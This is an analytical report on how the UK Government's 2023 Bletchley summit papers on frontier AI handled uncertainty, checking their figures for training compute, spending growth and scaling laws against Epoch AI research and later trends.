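# How the UK's 2023 frontier AI papers and their 2030 scenarios handled uncertainty

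## The papers published for the Bletchley summit

The UK Government's *Frontier AI* is a discussion paper about the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and the harm they might do. The government published it with two annexes in the last week of October 2023, as reading for an international summit it was about to host. Much of the material in the three papers concerns the future, including how fast AI systems would improve, what criminals would do with them, and whether people could keep control of them. Officials had to decide how sure to sound about each, and some of their answers can now be compared with what happened. The nearest date they worked to, 2025, has passed, and the government's scientists have since rewritten the work that looked ahead to 2030.

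The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), it was the first of its kind, and the UK convened it to find the next steps for developing the most advanced AI safely. The UK Government had published five objectives on 4 September. The first was a shared understanding of the risks and of the need for action. According to the law firm Lester Aldridge, the other four were a process for international collaboration, safety measures for individual organisations, joint research (including on how to test what AI systems can do) and a showcase of AI put to good use. The October papers fall under the first objective. The government reasoned that countries with a shared account of the risks could use it to decide how to manage them.

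### Who wrote what

The UK Government announced the papers in a press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), which lists three documents. The release is dated 25 October on gov.uk, but its text gives the publication date as "today (Thursday 26 October)".

The main paper published for the summit is a discussion paper covering what AI systems could do in late 2023, the reasons to expect improvement, and the risks of harm to society, misuse by bad actors, and loss of human control. It names no individual authors, but the address for requesting accessible copies belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The PDF version has a different title, the UK Government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), and the subtitle "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". Officials wrote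 that they had focused on evidence for risks, so the selection deliberately favours that evidence, though they report dissent in many places.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote the first annex, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The paper describes future risks and, in a few pages, five scenarios for 2030.

The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is much shorter. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that create new text, images or other content. Officials drew on research, expert opinion and intelligence assessments, and left out military uses. No department put its name to the paper, and GO-Science's reference list credits it to HMG (His Majesty's Government).

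Eight outside experts reviewed the discussion paper. They were Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing; Sara Hooker, who ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere; the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan; William Isaac of Google DeepMind; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center; Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face; Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute; and John McDermid, a specialist in safety engineering at the University of York. The group included both Narayanan, a well-known critic of inflated claims about AI, and Christiano, who has worked for years on the danger that AI systems escape human control. Their names lend the paper weight, but according to the acknowledgements it does not represent the panel's views, and its members "only provided comments for consideration". The acknowledgements do not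 record what any of them objected to.

GO-Science drew on a wider group. Between April and September 2023 it did desk research for Annex A and consulted more than 50 experts, whom it thanked for contributing "often with unreasonable deadlines". It names 50 people, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as officials from 18 public bodies. McDermid is the only person on both this list and the review panel. Seven of the 50 worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. This matters a little because GO-Science itself warned that commercial incentives were highly likely to influence what people in the industry say about AI. As with the panel, the people listed do not necessarily share the views in the paper.

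None of the three papers commits the government to a policy. The press release described the government as "officially" publishing a report on these risks for the first time, but the discussion paper's acknowledgements state that it "does not represent a policy position of HMG". Annex A opens with the line "Not a statement of government policy". The text of Annex B has no equivalent line, and officials called it an assessment. Despite its disclaimer, the discussion paper in one sentence states the UK Government's belief that more research into AI risk is needed. Officials also asked readers to treat the paper as "the start of a conversation", and GO-Science warned that many of its references were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

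### Models, compute and the frontier

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, in which they repeatedly run the model on examples, measure its errors and adjust the numbers a little. The best-known models of 2023 were large language models, the kind behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Such a model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text (pre-training). Developers then train it more briefly on selected material to steer it towards particular tasks and the behaviour they want (fine-tuning).

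For the summit, the UK Government defined frontier AI as models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today’s most advanced models". If "today’s" means October 2023, the standard is fixed, and a great many models released since then would meet it. GO-Science mostly used a moving standard. The scenarios in Annex A concern the most capable and general models available in 2030, and in the later full version, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024), GO-Science wrote that what counts as frontier will change over time. But elsewhere in Annex A it wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet the definition", which would mean that the models of 2023 were not quite frontier AI.

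The definition leaves out narrow systems, which do one task or a few, so the discussion paper does not cover DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a separate topic. The summit's scope was slightly wider and included narrow models with dangerous capabilities, for instance in bioengineering. The UK Government explained in its introduction to the summit that nobody could know how narrow or general the riskiest systems would be.

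Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications). A computer's power is a rate, measured in operations per second. The papers blur the two. In the body of the discussion paper, "compute" means the number of operations, but in the glossary it means processing power and hardware. The description of a chart in Annex B gives the computation used for training in operations per second, and shows it rising from about 0.1 "Peta" (10<sup>14</sup>) to "over 10 billion" (10<sup>10</sup>), which read literally is a ten-thousandfold fall. Presumably a second "peta" was left out, and the later figure should be 10<sup>25</sup>. The error doesn't affect the annex's argument, but anyone who checks its claims about compute has to work out which quantity is meant.

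A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The discussion paper refers to two benchmarks. MMLU is a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench is a large and varied collection of language tasks. A score measures how a model did on the test, and any conclusion about its ability to do useful or dangerous work outside the test is a further inference. GO-Science noted that a score will overstate a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data.

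### Four ways of expressing uncertainty

GO-Science gave several reasons why outsiders would struggle to predict how AI would develop. Developers knew more than anyone else about their next models, they disclosed little about training data, and experts disagreed even on how to measure progress. GO-Science added in Annex A that the developers themselves could not fully explain how their systems worked or say with certainty what the next ones would do. This uncertainty takes four forms across the three papers.

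The papers sometimes express uncertainty as a numerical range. GO-Science reported in Annex A that surveys conducted between 2011 and 2022 estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates ranging from 2040 to 2068. The range is the spread between surveys that asked different questions and used different definitions, rather than one forecaster's margin of error.

Elsewhere the papers use a probability word instead of figures. In Annex B, officials judged generative AI "unlikely" to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. The probability yardstick, a scale at the end of the annex, defines "unlikely" as a 25–35% chance. Annex A includes the scale too, but the discussion paper does not, although it also uses "likely" often.

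The discussion paper gives no figure or scale for the danger that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. The UK Government wrote only that experts "are in disagreement about the magnitude of risk". That is a fair description of the field, but it doesn't tell the reader whether experts are evenly split or mostly agree, with a few dissenters. More usefully, the paper goes on to explain the doubt by noting that studies had not yet compared what people could do with a frontier model and with existing tools such as web search.

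The remaining method is to describe alternative futures side by side, as GO-Science did with five versions of 2030. In one, a company launches a system that it claims can match people at almost any mental task. In another, progress stalls and investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing. GO-Science did not give a probability for either.

### Projections and scenarios

A projection extends a measured trend into the future along a single path. The discussion paper has a compact example in a note on the cost of training. The UK Government started from a reported $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, took spending to triple every year, and let the trend run for another seven years. In symbols, the cost after *t* years is

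$50 million × 3<sup>*t*</sup>.

Seven triplings multiply the starting figure by 2,187, which gives about $109 billion. The note's figure is $150 billion, which would take growth of roughly 3.1 times a year, so the difference is probably due to rounding. The result is very sensitive to the growth rate. If spending only doubled each year, the result would be $6.4 billion, and if it quadrupled, about $820 billion. The government used the figure to argue that keeping up the pace beyond 2030 would probably require new approaches, and did not present it as an amount developers would pay. The calculation assumes that the trend continues, which needs separate evidence.

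GO-Science built its scenarios by picking five factors that it judged both important and hard to predict, then writing stories in which they turn out differently, rather than by extending a trend. The factors were what AI can do, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and international politics. GO-Science chose this method partly because it distrusted quantitative forecasting for the purpose. In Annex A, it called such forecasting "a limited tool" that has to make assumptions about the future, can suffer from a narrow pool of expertise, and often over- or underestimates technological progress. A forecast may also miss things that are hard to put into a formula, such as what people could achieve by combining several AI systems, the effect of new laws, or whether the public will tolerate the results.

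GO-Science added that "scenarios are not predictions", and two of its choices make these scenarios especially unsuitable as predictions. It assumed no new government intervention, so that policymakers could test their own ideas against each scenario, and it deliberately left out largely benign futures. The five scenarios are also not necessarily equally likely. When GO-Science revised them in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), it treated estimating their likelihood as outside the scope of its work.

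The two methods also have to be judged differently in hindsight. In 2030 anyone will be able to compare the projected cost of a training run with what developers actually spent and calculate the error. The error in a scenario cannot be calculated this way, and GO-Science expected the real future to mix elements of all five anyway. It is fairer to judge the scenarios by whether they covered a wide enough range to include something like what happened, and whether anybody planned better for having read them, though both are much harder to measure.

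### The documents in order

GO-Science's scenarios exist in three versions with confusingly similar titles. The dates on gov.uk do not help distinguish them, because the October 2023 papers are now marked "Updated 28 April 2025". The landing page for the UK Government's *Frontier AI* (2023) lists only the addition of Annex C on that day.

- 25 October 2023: the discussion paper, "Frontier AI: capabilities and risks". The press release calls the publication day 26 October.
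- 25 October 2023: Annex A, "Future risks of frontier AI", by GO-Science. It contains the short version of the five scenarios.
- 25 October 2023: Annex B, "Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025".
- 28 April 2025: Annex C, the full "AI 2030 Scenarios" report by GO-Science, for which, together with Annex A, it consulted more than 70 experts. The web version bears the date January 2024. In October 2023 GO-Science had promised this report "shortly"; it took eighteen months to appear.
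- 15 June 2026: "AI Scenarios 2030", a new set of five scenarios by GO-Science, working with DSIT and the government's AI Security Institute. The PDF, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*, has an Annex A, B and C of its own, which have nothing to do with the lettering of 2023, and in it Annex C of 2025 goes by the name "the April 2024 report".

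## The claim that training compute would keep growing

Officials argued in the discussion paper that AI had improved quickly by 2023 because developers kept using more compute, more data and better algorithms. They expected this to continue for several years. The growth of these inputs is easier to check than whether larger inputs make systems more capable, because the UK Government gave a figure for each input.

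Officials wrote in the main text that the compute used in training had grown 55 million-fold over the previous decade, that better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed each year, and that training datasets had grown by over 50% a year. They attributed most of the growth in compute to higher spending and the rest to better hardware. The rates for these two causes appear only in note 73 of more than 240. Spending had risen by roughly 200% a year (a tripling), and the cost of compute had fallen by about 30% a year.

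| Quantity | Yearly change | Where it stands | Effect over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | none given | main text | 55 million-fold |
| Spending on compute | up about 200% | note 73, and as "3X" in note 89 | 59,000-fold |
| Cost of compute | down about 30% | note 73 | 35 times as much compute per dollar |
| Compute needed for a given result | halved | main text and note 73 | 1,000 times less |
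| Training data | up over 50% | main text | 58-fold |

The government published the 55 million figure, and the other ten-year figures come from compounding the yearly rates. It qualified those rates with "roughly", "about" and "over" but gave no ranges, although the research it cited for compute and spending includes ranges.

Most of that research came from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models. Its *Machine Learning Trends* is a public dashboard of such figures, designed and maintained by people including Jaime Sevilla, Ben Cottier, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Pablo Villalobos, whose names are also on the papers the government cited for compute, spending, algorithms and data. The main outside source for the rates is Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Figures from a single group tend to be consistent with each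 other, but an error in the shared data would affect all of them. Some attributions in the notes are also imprecise. Note 73 credits all its rates to a paper about the number of operations, and the one paper on data limits appears under Sevilla's name in note 75 and under Villalobos's in note 90.

### Where the 55 million comes from

The compute in a training run is the money spent on it multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys. Better algorithms don't affect this figure, because they change what a developer gets out of each operation and not the number of operations. The spending and hardware rates in note 73 should therefore multiply to 55 million, but over ten years they multiply to about 2.1 million (59,049 × 35.4), which is 26 times too small. To grow 55-million-fold in ten years, compute would have had to grow 5.9-fold a year, and the two rates imply only 4.3-fold.

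The likeliest explanation is that the "decade" lasted twelve years. The government cited Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, who collected 123 milestone AI systems published since 1952, estimated how many operations each took to train, and fitted straight lines to the logarithms of those totals. For the 98 systems published between 2010 and 2022, they found that compute doubled every 5.6 months. Twelve years contain 144 months, and so 25.7 doublings:

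2<sup>144/5.6</sup> = 2<sup>25.7</sup> ≈ 55 million.

The government did not show its working, so this is an inference, but the match is unlikely to be chance. The fitted line also rises about 60 million-fold, from about 10<sup>15</sup> operations to 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The two rates in note 73 multiply to 38 million over twelve years, which is close to 55 million given how heavily officials rounded the rates.

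Sevilla and colleagues gave a range of 5.0 to 6.2 months for that doubling time. Over twelve years, compute would grow about 470 million-fold at the shorter doubling time and 10 million-fold at the longer one. Earlier estimates had differed by much more. Amodei and Hernandez, using 15 systems, had found a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, while Lyzhov had found a doubling time of over two years between 2018 and 2020. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the differences to small samples and to the assumption that all systems follow one trend.

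The researchers proposed two trends, one for most systems and one for a large-scale group that began in late 2015, when a few corporations started training systems with 100 to 1,000 times more compute than the rest. Compute in the large-scale group seemed to double only every 9.9 months (range 7.7 to 17.1), or grow 2.3-fold a year. This looks like the more relevant rate for a paper about frontier AI, but the government didn't mention it. The case for leaving it out is that it rested on 16 systems, which the researchers had chosen by intuition, justifying the choice afterwards. They also allowed that the slowdown might be noise.

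The 55 million figure also fits poorly with the sentence around it, which contrasts systems that single researchers trained for a few pounds with ones that companies trained for many millions. Comparing such extremes gives a bigger number. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), Epoch AI's summary of the same research, puts growth since 2010 at 10 billion-fold. The result depends heavily on the starting point. Among systems published in 2010, Epoch AI lists one that took 3.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations to train and another that took 5.4 × 10<sup>16</sup>, about 150 times as many.

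### How Epoch estimated spending

The tripling of spending comes from Ben Cottier's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (Epoch AI, 2023). AI companies seldom publish what they pay for a training run, so Cottier estimated it by dividing the number of operations in the run by the number of operations a dollar buys. The number a dollar buys depends on the price and speed of the chips, how long the owner keeps them (he assumed two years) and how much of their top speed they reach in practice (he assumed 35%). On these assumptions, a $10,000 chip that can do 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second would provide about 2.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per dollar, and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would cost about $4.5 million.

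For 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, he found that the cost of the final training run had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (90% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.56), or 3.1-fold (2.3 to 3.6). For 25 large-scale systems published since late 2015, the cost had grown by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (0.1 to 0.4), or 1.6-fold. The cost of any single run could be several times higher or lower than he estimated. He was more confident in the growth rates, because an error that affects every system equally cancels out, but he still urged caution in extending them into the future.

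This method weakens the check on the 55 million. Epoch AI pointed out that subtracting the growth in chip performance per dollar (0.12 orders of magnitude a year) from the growth in compute (0.7) gives nearly the same spending figure. Multiplying the growth in spending by the growth in hardware performance per dollar therefore mostly reproduces the original compute figure. The agreement over twelve years shows that officials copied consistent numbers, but it isn't independent evidence that companies tripled their budgets every year.

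Note 73 makes a smaller error about hardware. It says the cost of compute falls by about 30% a year, "halving every 2 to 3 years", but a cost that falls by 30% a year halves in 1.9 years. The Epoch trend behind the figure is that performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, which means performance per dollar rises by 32% a year and cost falls by 24%. Officials probably mistook the rise in performance for the fall in cost. Over twelve years, this error overstates the gain in performance per dollar as 72-fold instead of 28-fold.

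### The $150 billion training run

In the main text, the government wrote that without new approaches, developers who kept up the pace past 2030 would have to spend "hundreds of billions of pounds" on compute for a single training run. Note 89 shows the calculation, which starts from $50 million for GPT-4 and reaches $150 billion. Exact tripling would give $109 billion. Epoch's figures suggest that the difference comes from rounding. Cottier also summarised his result as "approximately 0.5 orders of magnitude per year", which is 3.16-fold annual growth and gives $158 billion. Officials may have calculated with that rate and then written it as "3X".

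Neither total quite supports the main text. At the late 2023 exchange rate of roughly $1.20 to the pound, $150 billion is about £125 billion and $109 billion is about £90 billion.

The missing ranges matter more than the rounding. The table starts from the same $50 million and applies other growth rates, including those at the ends of Epoch's interval, for seven years.

| Yearly growth | Basis | Cost of one run in 2030 |
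|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Epoch AI's estimate for large-scale systems | $1.3 billion |
| 2-fold | for comparison | $6.4 billion |
| 2.3-fold | low end of Epoch AI's interval, all systems | $19 billion |
| 3-fold | note 89 as written | $109 billion |
| 3.1-fold | Epoch AI's central estimate, all systems | $135 billion |
| 3.6-fold | high end of Epoch AI's interval, all systems | $416 billion |
| 4-fold | for comparison | $819 billion |

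Epoch AI had already published a similar extrapolation, in which Cottier estimated when the most expensive training run would cost more than $233 billion, about 1% of US GDP in 2021. Extending the all-systems trend, which he called naive, gave 2032, with an interval of 2031 to 2036. His best guess was 2040, with an interval of 2033 to 2062, because he expected spending to slow. He said this adjustment relied partly on intuition. The government used the naive trend without mentioning his best guess or the interval.

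The starting point also differs. The most expensive run Cottier estimated was Google's Minerva, from mid-2022, at $3.27 million. At his central growth rate, costs rising from there would reach about $27 billion in mid-2030. Officials instead started from a press figure for GPT-4, which was about fifteen times higher and less than a year later, and applied a growth rate fitted to much cheaper systems. That may have been reasonable, since GPT-4 was a far bigger project, but it means that note 89 combines a starting cost and a growth rate from two different kinds of evidence.

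The government's one caveat in the main text was that more efficient algorithms might reduce the need for compute, so that compute "might not be a binding constraint". If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every year for seven years, a result that cost $109 billion with the algorithms of 2023 would cost about $850 million with those of 2030. Budgets wouldn't necessarily fall, though. Algorithms also improved while spending grew, so developers evidently used the savings to train more powerful systems.

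### What GPT-4 cost

The discussion paper gives three figures relevant to the cost of GPT-4. According to the main text, the total cost of developing the most capable models "runs into the tens of millions of pounds". The note to that sentence cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million (over £80 million). Note 89 gives $50 million for the compute alone.

These figures could all be true, because compute for the final training run is only part of a model's cost, which also includes staff, failed runs and experiments. But the government did not explain this, and the choice of figure changes the projection. Starting from $100 million, seven triplings give $219 billion, or about £180 billion, which is closer to the main text's "hundreds of billions of pounds" than any figure in note 89.

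In the PDF version, the UK Government linked note 89 to Epoch's dashboard as well as to Cottier's study. The dashboard doesn't settle the matter, because a reader commenting on Epoch's launch post pointed out that it listed $40 million for GPT-4, while OpenAI's chief executive had publicly confirmed more than $100 million. In the same post, Epoch promised confidence intervals and labels showing its degree of uncertainty, so officials had linked to a source that displayed the kind of information they left out.

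Note 72 gives a fourth and much larger sum, the "hundreds of millions or billions of pounds" of investment required for clusters that train the largest models. This sum isn't directly comparable with note 89, because a cluster can serve for years and Cottier's method charges each run only for the time it uses. If a developer buys $800 million of chips, keeps them for two years and spends three months on one run, the run costs $100 million by this method.

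### Totals described as speeds

The papers' confusion of totals with speeds extends to their charts. The discussion paper charts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT models from 2018 to 2023. Note 82, attached to the chart's caption, defines FLOP/S as floating point operations per second, a measure of "computing performance". The glossary defines FLOPS in the same way, and neither defines FLOP as a total. A machine that performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second needs about 116 days to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the size of the run is the total number of operations, not the speed.

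The same mistake produced the impossible compute figures in the UK Government's Annex B. The chart behind them has almost the same title as Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which measures total compute in petaFLOP (10<sup>15</sup> operations). This supports the guess that a second "peta" was left out of the description. With that correction, the figures imply a 100 billion-fold rise since 2010, about 1,800 times the growth given in the main paper published the same day. The two growth figures are compatible, because Annex B compares extremes and the main paper probably follows a line through the middle of the data, but neither paper explains this.

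### Chips and data as limits

Annex A covers what might stop the growth in more detail than the discussion paper. Government scientists at GO-Science wrote there that the companies' next models would probably take ten times as much compute as the current ones, and that the approach would probably falter only if at least one of four things happened. Compute could become scarce even for the leading laboratories, scaling laws could level off, high-quality training data could run out, or customers could adopt AI more slowly than expected. Readers can use this list to see what to watch for, which they can't do with a growth rate given without a range.

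The experts GO-Science consulted did not expect compute or data to hold back the next generation of models, though both might over a longer period. GO-Science noted that the semiconductor supply chain was highly concentrated and at risk of disruption, and that even without a disruption, the release dates of new chips such as Nvidia's GH200 would affect when new models arrived. The discussion paper states in its main text that manufacturers such as TSMC are reportedly expanding chip production, but puts the warning that bottlenecks might delay the expansion in the near term in note 88.

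The two papers differ more noticeably on data. GO-Science reported an estimate that demand for high-quality language data would outstrip supply by 2026. According to the discussion paper, keeping up the pace past 2030 would require finding data beyond what is readily available on the internet. One explanation is that good text runs out before text in general, but neither paper makes that distinction, and a policymaker who read both would have had two dates for what looks like the same problem. GO-Science also gave reasons why a shortage might not limit training. Developers had hardly begun to use the vast stock of non-language data, and some were experimenting with synthetic data, which AI systems generate. But it also mentioned copyright cases that could restrict access to data, and "model collapse", in which models get worse because their training data fills up with earlier models' mistakes.

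### The trends since 2023

Training compute has kept growing at least as fast as the government's figures implied. Epoch AI tentatively updated the trend using three times more data than in the 2022 study. By June 2024 the dashboard showed compute growing four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with similar growth among frontier models. The slower large-scale trend, which the government had left out, had largely disappeared. According to the 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The government's omission of the slower trend therefore turned out not to matter, although nobody could have been sure of that in October 2023.

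In June 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training frontier models had grown two- to threefold a year over eight years, and expected the largest models to cost over a billion dollars by 2027. By 2026 its estimate was 3.5-fold a year. The tripling in note 89 falls between the two and implies a cost of about $1.4 billion in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027. Cottier's best guess, that growth would slow to 1.6-fold from 2025, looks too low so far. None of this confirms the $150 billion. Seven years of growth would give $322 billion at 3.5-fold a year and $6.4 billion at twofold, so even the later estimates leave the cost of a run in 2030 uncertain by a factor of fifty.

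Hardware has improved faster than Epoch AI's older trend. Epoch estimates that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, equivalent to a 33% annual fall in the cost of the same performance, which happens to be close to the 30% in note 73. Performance per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a yearly average would have been a poor guide to any particular year.

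The 2024 dashboard estimates that algorithmic progress in language models is equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months. The government's yearly halving of the compute needed is within that range, towards the slow end. Over ten years, a doubling every 14 months would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 380, and a doubling every 5 months would cut it by a factor of nearly 17 million.

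Epoch AI gave a wider range of dates for the data shortage in 2024. It estimated the stock of public text written by people at around 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if they trained very intensively. GO-Science's date of 2026 is at the start of that range, and the discussion paper's date of 2030 is within it. Any shortage so far has not stopped the growth in compute.

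The fivefold growth rate describes the leading models as a group, so compute can still fall from one model to the next. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

On current figures, chip supply, the first item on GO-Science's list, looks the most strained. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, while the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year. Developers can cover some of the difference by training for longer. Otherwise, the largest runs' share of new chips must roughly double each year, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch still judges that its trends "appear set to continue through 2030", and the government expected developers to need new approaches after that year.

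## The step from more compute to more capable systems

More compute matters to a government only if it produces systems that can do more. In the discussion paper, the UK Government argued that researchers can predict how much extra compute and data will improve a model at guessing the next word of a text, and that models which guess better also tend to score higher on broad tests of knowledge and skill. Officials conceded that a high average score is a poor guide to whether a model will be able to do a particular task, such as finding a security flaw in a program. They mostly acknowledged that the evidence gets weaker as the argument goes on, but their conclusion is more confident than the text before it.

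### What scaling laws predict

Researchers measure how well a model predicts the next word with a number called the loss. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Models work with tokens rather than whole words.) The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. Lower losses mean better predictions. For a single word, a model that gave the right word a 10% chance has a loss of 2.3, and one that gave it a 20% chance has a loss of 1.6.

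A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for the loss to expect from a given amount of compute and data. Officials cited two papers for it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind the chatbots of 2023, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Their training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When they divided the compute well between a bigger model and more text, the loss followed a power law:

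loss = (*k* / compute)<sup>0.05</sup>

The constant *k* has no deeper meaning, because it depends on how the researchers split text into tokens. The exponent matters more, and it is small. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times (2<sup>20</sup>) as much compute. At this rate, even the 55 million-fold growth that officials reported for the previous decade would cut the loss by only about 60%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each doubling of model size or data also lowers the loss by only a few per cent. But the improvement was very regular over eight orders of magnitude of compute (a factor of 100 million), and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the top of that range.

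Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with more parts. They fitted it to over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

loss = *E* + *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The researchers estimated the other five numbers from their runs. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from using a finite model and from training it on a finite amount of text. A training run takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, which connects the formula to compute.

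Small changes in the loss can matter. With the values Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, for example, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens should have a loss of about 1.94. Ten times the compute, split equally between model size and training text, would lower it to about 1.86. The total falls by only 4%, but the part above the floor *E* (1.69) falls by 29%. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that the distance from such a floor might be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself.

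The two papers differ on how to use extra compute. With ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as big and used 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the difference partly to the learning rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to the model shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. Most of their models were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

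Developers had mostly followed the earlier advice. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. To test their own recommendation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Researchers had already corrected one of the two scaling laws that officials cited, but officials put both papers in a single note without mentioning the correction. The claim that the loss falls predictably still holds, but how far it falls depends on how developers divide compute between parameters and text, which researchers had recently got wrong.

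Kaplan and colleagues had also estimated where their law should break down. In their recipe, the amount of training text grows so slowly that a large enough model would have too little to reach the predicted loss. They put this point at 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, give or take a factor of ten, and thought it was many orders of magnitude away. Less than two years later, Gopher's training run took 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe mostly avoids the problem because the amount of text grows as fast as the model.

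Officials sensibly cautioned that nobody knew how long the trend would continue, although it had held over many orders of magnitude "without breaking". They could have gone further, because scaling laws describe past runs and have no agreed theory behind them. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why the loss follows a power law at all. The fitted numbers are also less certain than they looked. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to reproduce the Hoffmann formula from data reconstructed from the original charts, and found that the published values fitted those data poorly. The published confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. The worked example above therefore illustrates the formula but is a poor basis for predicting a real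 model's loss.

### From next-word error to test scores

Officials acknowledged that few people want a model only to predict words, but they used next-word prediction as an indicator because it is strongly correlated with performance on many other tasks. They wrote that a model that is extremely good at predicting code is more likely to be good at programming puzzles. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had called for research into whether lower loss (better prediction) would keep improving performance on the language tasks that matter.

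The main evidence in the discussion paper was a chart by David Owen of Epoch AI. Officials cited his research under another title, but a version of it appears in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). Owen compared the MMLU and BIG-Bench scores of 11 model architectures at 36 different sizes, across five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall performance rose fairly smoothly with compute, and the rise was consistent with an S-curve, which starts slowly, steepens, and flattens again near the top. Scores on any test with a maximum will flatten eventually, so the flat part isn't evidence that models have stopped improving, but a benchmark is only useful for forecasting until models get close to full marks.

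Owen's chart relates compute directly to scores, but the models also differed in other ways, such as training data and design. Chinchilla and Gopher are a cleaner comparison because they used the same compute. The Hoffmann formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. This is only one pair of models, but it supports the idea that a slightly lower loss can go with a noticeably better test score.

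The discussion paper also gives a good reason not to rely too heavily on the correlation. Officials wrote that a pre-trained model is significantly better than humans at predicting the next word of a random document. They also reported that these models state false answers with high confidence, become less reliable over long sequences of steps, and sometimes fail in very basic ways to apply what was in their training data. A system can therefore outperform people at the task that scaling laws cover and still fail at work that most people can do.

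GO-Science lost this distinction in Annex A, where it used "Scaling Laws" to mean the trend of larger models and more compute leading to better capabilities and benchmark scores. The trend is real, but officials inferred it in the discussion paper from scaling laws and a correlation. Someone who read only Annex A would think researchers had found a law about capabilities. The discussion paper makes a smaller mistake of the same kind in the text description of its chart from Hoffmann and colleagues. According to the description, error falls across "a broad range of metrics", but the chart covers one metric, training error, and the caption refers to a broad range of training runs.

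### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

An average over many tasks is easier to predict than a single task because some of the errors cancel out. In a later version of his paper, Owen tested this by extrapolating across a tenfold increase in compute. His predictions of the average score on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks were off by 6 percentage points on average. His predictions for individual tasks were off by 18 on average, though still much better than chance.

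Officials wrote that performance at specific real-world problems was "much harder to predict" than average performance, and that users had often discovered surprising abilities after a model's release. The example cited in note 48 is instead a surprising inability, the "reversal curse", in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

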